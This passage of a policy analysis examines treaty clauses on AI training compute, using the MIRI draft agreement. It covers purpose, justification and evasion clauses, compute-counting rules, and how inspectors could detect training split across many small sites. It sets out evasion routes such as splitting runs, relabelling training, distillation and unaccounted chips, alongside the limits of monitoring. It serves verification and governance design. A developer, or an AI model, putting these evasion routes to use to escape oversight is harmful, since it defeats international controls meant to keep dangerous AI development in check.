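> No Party shall carry out or permit AI training of types and in quantities that have no justification for the permitted purposes in the annex.

A company that wanted a better product would be in breach if its training did not fit a purpose in the annex, whatever it hoped for. Nearly everything would then depend on the list. Most of the material for one is already in the MIRI draft, which allows exceptions to its thresholds for some purposes and expressly leaves research on specific applications free. The annex might permit:

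- training for specific tasks, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and self-driving vehicles;
- evaluations of the safety of AI systems;
- further training of existing models, up to the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP;
- teaching, and academic research that does not improve the general methods of training.

The CWC's list of permitted purposes begins with peaceful ones, including industry as a whole, but an AI annex could not exempt industry so broadly. A plastics factory's peaceful purpose makes its chlorine safe enough because the factory turns the chlorine into plastic, but a commercial AI developer's peaceful purpose does not make a powerful model safe, because the model is the product. The annex would therefore have to describe kinds of system rather than kinds of owner or motive. It also could not end with "other peaceful purposes", as the CWC's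 first heading does, because nearly every AI company could claim them.

Even the narrow headings could be abused. Drug discovery is on the list, but researchers turned a drug-design model into a generator of poisons in under six hours. Safety evaluation has the same problem as the Pentagon's vaccine-resistant anthrax did under the BWC. Somebody who wants to learn how a dangerous model behaves may have to train one first, and the finished model is the same whatever the reason. The MIRI draft therefore requires permission for each exception. In the earlier version, two-thirds of a 15-member council had to approve each one. In the current version, the head of the technical body decides, and either the United States or China can veto.

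The test works best on a narrow task. Suppose a company says it is training a program to read chest X-rays, and similar published programs took about 10^19 FLOP. If the company has used 8 × 10^21, that is 800 times what the purpose seems to need, yet still below the draft's monitoring threshold. The same calculation exposed Iraq's purchases of growth medium. The type of training can be even more revealing. A program for reading X-rays has to be trained on X-rays, so the company would need to explain why it had also used trillions of words of general text and computer code.

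General-purpose models have no such benchmark. A country's hospitals can use only a limited amount of growth medium, but a developer can nearly always improve a general assistant by training it for longer. If the annex permitted general assistants, that purpose could justify almost any amount of training compute, just as a large plastics factory could justify almost any amount of chlorine. If the annex did not permit them, a start-up that trained a tiny language model with 10^20 FLOP would be in breach, although the MIRI drafters deliberately left such work unrestricted. The annex could permit general-purpose training up to a stated amount, but that amount would be another compute threshold.

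Someone also has to produce the figures. Under the BWC, the accuser must show that a stock has no justification, and the holder has no duty to declare anything. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. He suggests designing tests that would convince the public, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

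Neither arrangement suits small runs. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that present tests cannot certify that a system is safe, so a duty to prove safety would amount to a ban on training. Righetti's tests need a finished model, so they cannot be run on a hidden one. A justification clause could instead divide the burden of proof. The accuser would first have to point to specific facts, such as compute or data that did not match the stated task. The developer would then have to explain them and show its records, and a refusal would count as evidence against it. Article XI of the MIRI draft has a timetable that would suit this, giving an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, half the time the CWC allows.

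Developers could meet this burden only if they had kept records. A treaty might require everyone who trains a model above some modest size to keep, but not submit, a short log of the code, data, chips and hours used. Developers below that size would not need a log but would still be bound by the prohibition. Honest people may lose or delete their logs. Iraq could not clear itself after burning its papers, and the American tax auditors found that agents often seized money without considering the owner's plausible explanation. A missing log should therefore be grounds for an inquiry, but not enough to establish a violation.

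### A ban on evasion

The American law on splitting cash deposits suggests a clause that applies to the arrangement and not to the model. An illustrative evasion clause might read:

> No Party shall arrange AI training, or the ownership, location or use of AI chips, mainly in order to stay below a limit in this agreement, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so.

Such a clause would be broader than Article V(3) of the MIRI draft. It would cover a government that buys chips sixteen at a time, and it would cover training as well as hardware. An accuser would not have to show that anyone wanted a superintelligence, so the objection about well-meaning developers would not apply. A company that splits up its training to avoid inspection would break the clause even if it only wanted a better chatbot.

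International tax law has a similar rule. In 2016, governments working through the OECD adopted a convention to stop companies from routing income through a country only to benefit from its tax treaties. A company loses the benefit if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the circumstances, that obtaining it was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The company can keep the benefit if it establishes that granting it would accord with the treaty's aim. An AI treaty could likewise let officials infer purpose from the facts and give companies a chance to answer. Proving that evasion was "one of the principal purposes" is also easier than proving that an arrangement was "mainly" for evasion, since an evader can usually find a second reason.

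In one important case, the illustrative wording prohibits what the limit is meant to encourage. A laboratory plans a run of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, learns that it would need approval from inspectors, and instead trains a smaller model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP. It has broken the clause because it made the change mainly to stay below a limit, even though the smaller model is probably less dangerous. The clause would need a further sentence saying that using less computation does not by itself break it. It would then apply only to people who keep the larger total and divide, move or relabel it.

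That sentence also restricts what the clause can cover. A developer whose improved methods produce a dangerous model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP has not evaded the limit, so only a ban on the aim or a duty to justify the training could cover the work. The clause would also miss some large divided runs. If ten thousand volunteers train a model together on their home computers because none of them can afford a data centre, the total may far exceed the limit, but they did not divide the work to escape it. A counting rule covers them regardless of why they divided the work.

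The evasion clause would protect some people whom a rule about effects would not. For example, a university might own sixteen chips in each of ten departments because the departments have separate budgets. That would be a good answer to a charge of evasion, but a weaker one under the paragraph of the MIRI draft that forbids governments to spread chips over too many places, because that paragraph applies whatever the reason for spreading them.

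### Who would apply the words

Each of the three clauses relies more on judgement than a numerical threshold does. A procedure in the MIRI draft could make that judgement more predictable for private developers. Every government sends a representative to the research controls division of the coalition's technical body. Under Article VIII, the division clarifies the boundaries of restricted research and answers questions from researchers and organisations. A purpose clause could use the same division, so that a university unsure about a project could ask before starting it. Neither Bond's prosecutors nor the owners of the restaurants and petrol stations had such a body to consult.

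Governments would be harder to bind. In the earlier version of the draft, the council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and settled most questions by majority vote. In the current version, its initial members are the United States and China, which must agree on every positive decision. Scher and colleagues chose this because the two countries lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. The council decides whether a government has violated the agreement and reviews any use of force under Article XII, so either member could block a finding against itself. That matters less for a numeric cap, because other governments with the figures could tell that a run had exceeded it. But a charge that the United States or China had trained a small model for a forbidden purpose, or without a good reason, would depend on an interpretation that the accused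 government could veto.

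## Which kinds of split or disguised training would the clause cover?

Suppose that everybody agrees on what a developer did, and the only question left is whether it broke the treaty. Most ways of ending up under a compute threshold are versions of five cases:

- one run spread over many small sites, such as the hundred sites with sixteen chips each;
- one model trained in successive runs, each under the limit;
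- training declared as something else, such as running a finished model, producing data or building a permitted narrow system;
- work divided among companies or countries;
- a run that is small because methods have improved.

Whether a threshold covers these cases depends on what it adds up. A plain threshold gives a number and leaves readers to decide what counts as one run, while a counting rule tells them. An illustrative counting rule, built from the definition in the MIRI draft agreement and the EU's guidelines, might read:

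> The size of a training run is the sum of all computation, in any place, at any time and by any person, that contributed to the parameters or the training data of the resulting model.

The table compares a plain threshold, this counting rule and the three model clauses. "Yes" means the conduct breaks the rule. Two cases take up more than one row because their variants have different answers.

| Case | Plain threshold | Counting rule | End-purpose clause | Justification clause | Evasion clause |
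|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run over many sites | Unclear | Yes | Only with a forbidden aim | If the total does not fit the task | If the developer spread it out to escape a limit |
| Successive runs on one model | No | Yes | Only with a forbidden aim | If officials judge the runs together | If the developer divided it to escape a limit |
| New model trained on an earlier model's output | No | Disputed | Only with a forbidden aim | If officials judge both models together | If the developer did it to escape a limit |
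| Training declared as running a model | Yes | Yes | Only with a forbidden aim | If the real training does not fit a permitted purpose | Yes |
| Producing data for training | No | Yes, with exemptions | Only with a forbidden aim | If the total does not fit the task | If the developer used an exemption to escape a limit |
| General model declared as a narrow system | Yes, above the limit | Yes, above the limit | Only with a forbidden aim | Yes, unless the annex permits general models | Yes, above the limit |
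| Work divided among companies or countries | Unclear | Yes, but liability is unclear | Only partners with a forbidden aim | If officials judge the shares together | If the partners arranged it to escape a limit |
| Small run made possible by better methods | No | No | Only with a forbidden aim | Depends on the annex | No |

The end-purpose clause would apply in nearly the same way to each kind of split or disguised training, because it depends on what the developer was trying to build, not on how they organised the work.

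### One run in many places

The MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Because the definition does not mention buildings, owners or numbers of machines, a hundred sites that adjust one shared set of parameters are carrying out one run, and its size is their combined total. The draft also requires governments to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with an estimate of the total, so an unreported run of that size is a breach from its first day. An evasion clause would also apply from the first day, but the accuser would have to prove a motive.

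Unless a training run is defined by its total compute across all sites, a developer could argue that each site did a small run of its own. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, measure a run this way and expect better methods to let many data centres carry out a single run together.

If the sites train separate models and combine them only at the end, the treaty needs an extra sentence, because each model has its own parameters until then. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute used for every model whose parameters go into the combined one. A treaty that copied this rule would leave almost nothing for a purpose clause to cover in such cases.

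### One model in many rounds

The MIRI definition works less well when a developer divides training over time. Its examples include curriculum training, in which a model learns in planned stages, which suggests that the stages count as one run. But the draft also defines post-training, the further training of a model after its main run, as "a training run". Neither the definitions nor the article on thresholds provides for adding these runs together.

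Suppose a company takes a published model and trains it further in twelve rounds of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each. No round is large enough to need approval, but together they come to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the draft would forbid in a single run. The company could fairly argue from the wording that each round complied with the rule. An evasion clause would defeat that argument if the company had chosen the size of the rounds to stay under the limit.

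A counting rule would do so whatever the company's reasons. For existing models, the count should start on the day the treaty takes effect, because many published models already took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and any further training would otherwise be a breach. The count should also include only the training in each model's own history. If a thousand hobbyists each adapt the same published model with 10^20 FLOP, they use 10^23 between them, but none of the resulting models contains more than 10^20 of new training.

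### Where the count has to stop

A developer can also train a new model on the output of an earlier one, a technique called distillation. The new model learns from the earlier one without copying its parameters. If the earlier model took 9 × 10^21 FLOP to train and the new one took 4 × 10^21, the total of 1.3 × 10^22 is above the draft's monitoring threshold, though neither training run exceeds it alone.

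Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the training of both a model and an earlier model whose output helped train it. They warn that standards which leave out the earlier model may have very little effect. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the cost of training a more powerful model whose output DeepSeek used. They say the Commission's draft guidelines also counted such earlier models, but the final version exempts them.

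Exemptions are needed because the web is full of text that large models wrote. If the count included every model whose output a developer had used, almost no developer could stay under the threshold. The Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data. Casper and colleagues exempt anything a developer can obtain openly and for free, but add that regulators may want to count whatever the developer itself released shortly before it began work, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource.

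But every exemption gives developers another way to avoid the rules. A developer could comply with a six-month rule by waiting seven months. An evasion clause is most useful here. It would cover a developer who published a model, or waited, in order to use the exemption, but not the many who build on public models for ordinary reasons. A counting rule cannot separate these two groups, because their computation may be identical.

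### Training under another name

If a developer adjusts a model's parameters while declaring that it is only running the model, the declaration has no legal effect. The definition of training depends on what the computation does, so once the facts are known, the threshold applies and a purpose clause adds nothing.

Generating training data falls outside the MIRI definition because it changes no parameters. If a developer uses 8 × 10^21 FLOP to generate data and 6 × 10^21 to train on it, only the 6 × 10^21 counts under the draft, and that amount needs no approval. Under the Commission's method, the total is 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, as long as the data are private. This method also counts the compute used to generate data that the developer discards, so if the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

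A model can also become more capable without any change to its parameters, for instance through better instructions or more computation for each answer. The counting rule and the end-purpose and justification clauses cover only training, so they would not apply. The evasion clause mentions the use of chips, and might apply to a developer who moved work out of training to stay below a limit. Otherwise the accuser would have to rely on Article I of the MIRI draft, which is not limited to training. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on a model's main training run, but accept that agreements may later have to deal with what happens after it.

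Claims to be building a narrow system are harder to judge. The Commission normally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. But it says a model trained with ten times as much to transcribe speech is outside the rules if it can do little else, and it says the same of models that play chess or forecast the weather. Each example depends on what the finished model can do, whereas regulators enforcing a ban on training would have to decide before the model is finished.

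The law is simple when the label is false. A developer who gets permission for an oversized medical model but trains a general one has no permission for the model it trained, so the ordinary threshold applies. An honest label on a borderline system is harder to handle. A program that writes software has a specific application, but that application includes writing the software that trains AI. The developer has hidden nothing, so the evasion clause does not apply. A justification clause would at least require a decision, because the annex would have to either permit such programs or not. The justification clause is also the only rule that makes a false label matter below the limit, where a developer needs no exception and so gains nothing by lying under the other rules.

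### Several owners

If two companies in different countries each did 6 × 10^23 FLOP of work on one model, the total of 1.2 × 10^24 would be above the threshold in the MIRI draft's ban. But the draft forbids a government to let anyone in its jurisdiction "conduct" a run above the threshold, and each government could answer that its company had conducted only half of one. A rule for counting the compute would establish the size of the run but not who conducted it. The simplest fix is to also forbid taking part in a run above the threshold, as the draft already does for prohibited research.

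EU law makes one company responsible for each model. According to the Commission, a company that has another company build a model for it and then puts the model on the market is responsible. In a consortium, the responsible party is usually the coordinator, but the Commission would decide case by case. Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities as one developer if they are "in formal partnership", which would not cover two companies with only an informal understanding. An evasion clause would cover them, because it depends on why they divided the work, not on whether they signed a contract.

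Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and four other companies successively modify it, each adding 30 per cent to the training compute of the version it receives. The last version contains 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP of work, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. None of the four passed the Commission's one-third mark, so none would normally become responsible as a developer. An evasion clause applies if the companies planned this, but not if each simply improved the model it received. In that case, the breach would be found only by counting the compute added by every owner.

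The fourth company would be in breach, though it may not know how much compute the others used. The Commission allows for this by letting a company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute compare its own with a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. A treaty could use a similar default, or require developers to publish a model's compute history along with the model.

Divided work raises a different problem for the end-purpose clause, because the partners may not share the same aim. A company that trains part of a model for a fee may not care what its customer wants to build, and so would have no forbidden aim itself. Its government might still be in breach for permitting the customer's project if that project was also on its territory.

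### When the run really is small

Better methods can bring a developer below a threshold without any splitting or relabelling of training runs. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a training run that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* / *r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. It will reach a lower amount *D* after log(*C*/*D*) / log(*r*) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10^24 FLOP job needs 10^23 | Time until it needs 10^22 |
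|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 14 months |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, MIRI raised the possibility of the sixtyfold rate in a later post, and the sixfold rate is a middle case for comparison. All three describe how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. They do not show how much compute a system more capable than any existing model would need, and nobody knows whether the rate would stay steady over a hundredfold fall.

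Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Another jump of that size would immediately cut a 10^24 job to 1.4 × 10^23. Reaching 10^22 would then take another 2.4 years at the threefold rate.

Treaty officials could lower the limits to keep pace. Casper and colleagues recommend reviews, perhaps every quarter or every six months. To match a threefold yearly fall, each quarterly review would have to cut the training thresholds by about 24 per cent. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest chip cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate. The MIRI draft's allowance of sixteen H100s would drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after two and less than one after three. After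 4.2 years the monitoring threshold would be 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a little over a day on the draft's assumptions. By then the rules would apply to ordinary computers and student projects.

If officials leave the limits unchanged, a developer who uses 9 × 10^21 FLOP and an excellent method complies with them. The evasion clause does not apply, because the developer has not divided, moved or renamed a larger total. This is true even of a laboratory that looked for efficient methods because of the limit, since the clause has to exempt anyone who simply uses less computation.

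A counting rule may apply when a small run is the last step of a large project. Before its final run, a developer often trains many trial models to find the best settings. If it makes 200 trial runs of 10^20 FLOP each and then a final run of 9 × 10^21, it has used 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP in total. The MIRI definition of a training run includes such searches if they are large, so the project would need approval. The Commission, by contrast, leaves out exploratory work that helps the final model only through what people learn from it. Casper and colleagues regard such research as a grey area, and want developers to itemise and justify what they leave out. Once somebody publishes the method, though, other developers can use it without any trial runs to count.

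A justification clause could cover the small run, but an accuser could no longer use the amount of compute as evidence, because the new method makes that amount look modest. The accuser would have to rely on the type of training, which would not indicate a violation if the developer openly trains a general assistant and the annex permits one of that size.

To use the end-purpose clause, an accuser would have to show that the developer wanted a system the treaty prohibits, that the people who directed the work had that aim, and that this training run served it rather than another project in the same laboratory. The developer need not have succeeded. Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models of that size to be safe with current methods, and wanted a margin in case methods improved. A developer who uses 10^22 FLOP to match one of today's 10^24 models has gained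 an ability that the margin was meant to keep from unsupervised developers. But it has not aimed at superintelligence, so the first element is a problem even if the developer admits everything.

Drafters could close that gap by defining prohibited systems relative to existing ones. The annex might list a set of tests, along with the scores that the best models trained with 10^24 FLOP had reached when the treaty took effect, and forbid anyone to aim for those scores without approval. An accuser would then need evidence that a developer was aiming for those scores, rather than a theory about superintelligence. But developers would also know the tests, and could aim for a system that does well at tasks the tests don't measure.

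A rule about methods might cover small runs more directly. The MIRI draft's whitelist of approved training techniques applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP, so developers may use any technique below that. Extending the whitelist to every run would subject students and hobbyists to inspection. The treaty could instead forbid anyone to use techniques that came out of prohibited research, whatever the size of the run. This would cover a developer with no forbidden aim and nothing to hide, which none of the three clauses does reliably. But officials would have to say which techniques were banned, and a public list would draw attention to them, as governments feared with Novichoks.

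## Could inspectors prove that separate sites served one prohibited training run?

A counting rule or an evasion clause can cover a hundred small sites only if someone knows the sites are connected. An inspector who enters one of them will find sixteen lawful AI chips, and the owner may deny any connection to the other ninety-nine sites.

### A ban that an owner could deny breaking

MIRI's Technical Governance Team found this weakness in its own draft, which already counted linked sites as one cluster because their chips were "networked to perform workloads together". A member of the team concluded in an April 2026 post that other states would have had trouble enforcing the rule. An evader could have spread thousands of chips among small sites, each below the registration limit, and if inspectors found one, its owner could have denied doing anything prohibited.

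The team responded by adding a limit on accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. A cluster now needs registration if either its computing capacity or its accelerator memory exceeds that of sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory in total. Memory restricts the size of the model a site can work on, so the new limit makes an unregistered site less useful to an evader. The post estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model close to the state of the art and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. Every extra site needs equipment, premises and technicians, any of which might expose the operation.

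The modelling appears in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also from MIRI. Rahman agrees on the number of sites but estimates a smaller increase in cost, roughly 50 per cent for a model of 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates extrapolate from experiments much smaller than the runs they describe. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware that no registration rule covers, that monitoring internet traffic would probably not reveal it, and that a regulator who found one site might be unable to prove what it belonged to. Rahman thinks that chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections could together make such operations detectable again, although none alone would defeat a determined government.

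The new limit would not cover the hundred sites in the earlier example. Sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, and the definition covers only clusters with more than that. Each site would still look lawful, and an accuser would still have to prove that the sites served one training run.

The phrase "networked to perform workloads together" describes what chips do, not their owner's purpose, but it was hard to enforce for a reason that also applies to purpose clauses. An inspector can work out a site's memory from the model numbers of the chips in one room, but that room may not contain evidence that the site belongs to a network or that its owner has a forbidden aim. Under a purpose clause, the accuser would still have to prove the connection between sites, and would also have to prove the owner's motive.

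The original wording is still useful because, without it, an owner could admit that the sites were linked and reply that each was below the limit. Under broad wording, existing evidence of such links can establish a breach, but the draft needed a number to make that evidence easier to get.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

To prove that separate sites served one prohibited run, an accuser must show where the chips are, what they computed, and that they computed it together. The end-purpose and evasion clauses also require evidence of the developer's aim. The table compares the main sources of proof researchers have proposed.

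| Source of proof | Location of the chips | Activity | Aim | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply-chain records | Yes, for recorded chips | No | Only a hint, from odd purchases | Trade records now; a full register soon |
| Declarations checked against actual use | Only confirms declared sites | Yes, at declared sites | No | Simple checks now; reliable ones need research |
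| On-chip mechanisms | Yes, if the chip can report it | Potentially | No | Location checks soon; secure metering takes years |
| Challenge inspections | Yes, for the site inspected | Yes, if equipment or records survive | Sometimes, from documents | Now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes, if the person knows | Yes, if the person knows | Yes, if the person knows | Now, but with unknown reliability |

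The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues depends heavily on chip records. Each government would have to register every cluster above the limit, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, which would stop a government from writing off chips it has kept. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and one maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

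Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, partly because many separate sites may be able to act as one. Chips bought before the agreement would be the hardest to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Searching for the buildings would not account for all of these, because satellites can usually pick out a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide it, but become much less reliable below that size.

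A register also does not show what chips are doing, and the draft's register does not list sets of sixteen chips. The owners of such sets would appear, at best, in whatever sales records governments collect.

Declarations supply the missing information about activity, but only for declared sites. Under the MIRI draft, the operator of a registered cluster may have to declare what its chips are doing. Inspectors could then rerun some of the declared work to check the result, and compare the declaration with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check declarations later. A recorder would make a coded, time-stamped fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. If inspectors asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched that traffic. The method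 does not address undeclared computers.

These checks could reveal that several declared data centres were secretly sharing a run, because the parts of a run have to exchange data. They would not help with a site that has no recorder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software identified AI training from outside measurements with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but in data centres where nobody was trying to deceive it. Even perfectly accurate software would flag a university's small, lawful run along with an evader's, since both are training.

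With on-chip mechanisms, the chips themselves would produce the evidence. A chip could show roughly where it is by replying to a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is close. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

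Metering, in which a chip counts its own operations, would help more against split training, because officials could add up the counts from different sites. H100s already have such counters, but they were designed for debugging and do little to stop an owner from falsifying the figures. By one estimate, secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Scher and colleagues think existing chips could be adapted in one to two years if governments are already tracking them, but Rahman doubts that many older chips can be adapted at all. The counts alone would not show that two chips had worked on the same model, so a secure meter would also have to record which model each operation changed.

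Physical inspections need no new technology, so governments could start them now. Rahman cites as a precedent the American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, up to 18 a year from 2011. Inspectors could link sites by finding identical copies of a partly trained model, records of exchanges with other addresses, or invoices paid by the same company. Rahman expects that inspecting one site could expose a wider operation, and recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites together.

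But the CWC's timetable can give an operator five days' warning, and erasing a disk takes far less time than that. If the disk is blank, the inspectors have only the sixteen chips and the operator's explanation to go on.

The MIRI draft also leaves unclear who could order an inspection. Its Executive Council approves challenge inspections. If that counts as a "proactive" decision, which needs every member's agreement, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The April post assumes that each of them could carry out inspections, so the drafters may not intend a veto. The treaty text should rule one out, as the CWC does.

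People are the only source in the table that could regularly supply evidence of an aim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use devices in or near the chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

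Splitting a run among many sites creates more potential whistleblowers, because more people have to install and maintain the equipment. Rahman suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. But a technician who looks after one rack may not know what it is for, and a manager who does know may fear prison or worse. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but weak against states. For example, the West waited about fifteen years for a defector to explain the Soviet germ programme.

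Interviews can expose contradictions, as they did in Iraq. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help but could also be abused. Intelligence agencies can intercept orders that would prove intent, but other governments may be unable to check the agencies' claims.

Together, these methods could probably prove a connection between sites if inspectors reached a site while it was running, or if someone who knew the whole plan disclosed it. Otherwise, the accuser would have only a list of sites with sixteen chips each. Most of the technical methods also assume much larger sites. Baker and colleagues, for example, limit their study to uses of thousands of chips over several months to avoid intruding on smaller projects.

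### Counting chips as inspectors counted growth medium

UN inspectors subtracted Iraq's declared and justified use of growth medium from the total it had acquired. Treaty officials could do the same with a country's AI chips.

| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made or imported | 500,000 |
| Less: in registered data centres | 440,000 |
| Less: exported, with matching records abroad | 15,000 |
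| Less: destroyed under supervision | 20,000 |
| Less: in small unregistered sets, according to sales records | 20,000 |
| Unexplained | 5,000 |

The remainder of 5,000 H100s is only 1 per cent of the total, but under the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, those chips could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days if they worked together as efficiently as one data centre. Two sites with sixteen chips each could do it in about a year. To rule that out, officials would have to account for all but about thirty of the half million chips. An error of 1 per cent in the import figures could mean that no chips are really unaccounted for, or that 10,000 are.

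The line for small unregistered sets is a bigger problem. Its 20,000 chips would make up 1,250 sets of sixteen. An evader's hundred sites could be among them, with accurate sales records, and the account would still balance. The subtraction detects only missing chips, so it would not reveal split training on chips whose owners are known.

Chips also differ from growth medium because training does not use them up. Bacteria consume the medium, and any left over spoils within a few years, so a tonne can produce only a limited amount of anthrax. A chip can run continuously for years, so an inspector has to account for the chips' time as well as their number. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre records what its chips do, lets others verify the records, and shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation.

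Take an imaginary data centre with 2,000 H100s. In a 30-day month it has 1,440,000 chip-hours available. Its records show 1,000,000 hours spent running existing models for customers, 150,000 on approved training and 270,000 when chips were idle or under repair. That leaves 20,000 hours unexplained. At the draft's assumed speed, one H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the unexplained time is enough for

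20,000 × 3.6 × 10^18 = 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is seven times the amount at which the draft requires monitoring, but less than a tenth of the amount it bans. To show that no unreported run could have reached the monitoring threshold that month, the operator would have to account for all but about 2,800 hours (0.2 per cent) of the total.

A false entry would matter more than the gap. If the chips were secretly training during the 270,000 hours listed as idle, they could have performed 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the ban's threshold. A power meter might reveal this, since busy chips use far more electricity than idle ones. The hours listed as running models are harder to check. They are equivalent to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so an operator who secretly trained during a third of them could have exceeded the threshold.

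The comparison with Iraq's hospitals is weakest here because the use of AI services has no fixed limit, so an operator can always say that customers asked more questions. Bills and customer records could confirm that claim for a commercial company, but not for a defence ministry that runs models for its own staff without billing them.

The Iraqi method is better suited to a single suspicious buyer. Suppose a delivery company with 100 depots buys 1,600 H100s, sixteen for each depot, and says they are for planning routes. If similar companies each do the same job with 40 chips in total, 1,560 are unexplained. The quantity does not fit the stated purpose, and buying in lots of sixteen would make sense as a way to avoid the register. A treaty could reasonably make such a discrepancy grounds for an inspection, once the company has been asked to explain it.

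The company might be waiting to resell the chips at a higher price, or renting them out. The type of chip would reveal less than the type of growth medium did in Iraq, because the same H100 can plan routes, run a chatbot or train one. The discrepancy would show only that the company had probably lied. To prove a prohibited run, inspectors would still need a witness or records from the machines.

The calculation works only under some demanding conditions:

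- somebody has kept records of small sales, and the buyers of different lots have a connection that investigators can find;
- the records cover chips bought before the agreement, including second-hand ones;
- the count includes every kind of chip that can contribute, although Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis;
- officials know roughly how much compute the declared purpose needs;
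- the owner has a duty to answer.

Even then, an unexplained remainder may mean only that an honest owner has lost the paperwork.

### What the checks would cost

To rerun a declared training job, inspectors need the code, the data and the model, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft would give inspectors supervised access to all the training data and code, with rules against copying them. Companies would still worry about spies among the inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose doing the comparison on small computer clusters that both sides have secured, or with devices that report only whether a declaration is true. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Many of these tools do not exist yet, and none has been tested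 against a government that wants to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could often make up for missing technology with more physical access, but that access would also expose more secrets.

Military sites make the trade-off harder. The draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, because armies and intelligence agencies would otherwise refuse to take part. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may find this unfair. Inspections would also be lighter in buildings that a government controls completely, where it could most easily run a secret project.

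Wider inspection would also produce more false accusations. Suppose there were 10,000 sites with sixteen chips each, 100 of them part of a secret training run, and a test that was right 95 per cent of the time for both secret and innocent sites. The test would correctly flag 95 secret sites, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so about five in six flagged sites would be innocent. Real error rates are unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

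Flagged owners would then have to open their records. Baker and colleagues note that officials could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as they can in nuclear inspections. A treaty that allows this will catch some evaders, but it will also penalise companies that withhold records only to protect their designs. A mistake could do serious harm, since the MIRI draft allows force as a last resort.

How much uncertainty to accept is a political question even when the evidence is technical. An essay in War on the Rocks recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests. The number of inspections each side proposed reflected how much doubt its government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. Their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Governments negotiating over AI could similarly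 decide to leave out small sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that states' willingness to accept intrusive checks may depend on how much they distrust one another, and that no single method is foolproof.

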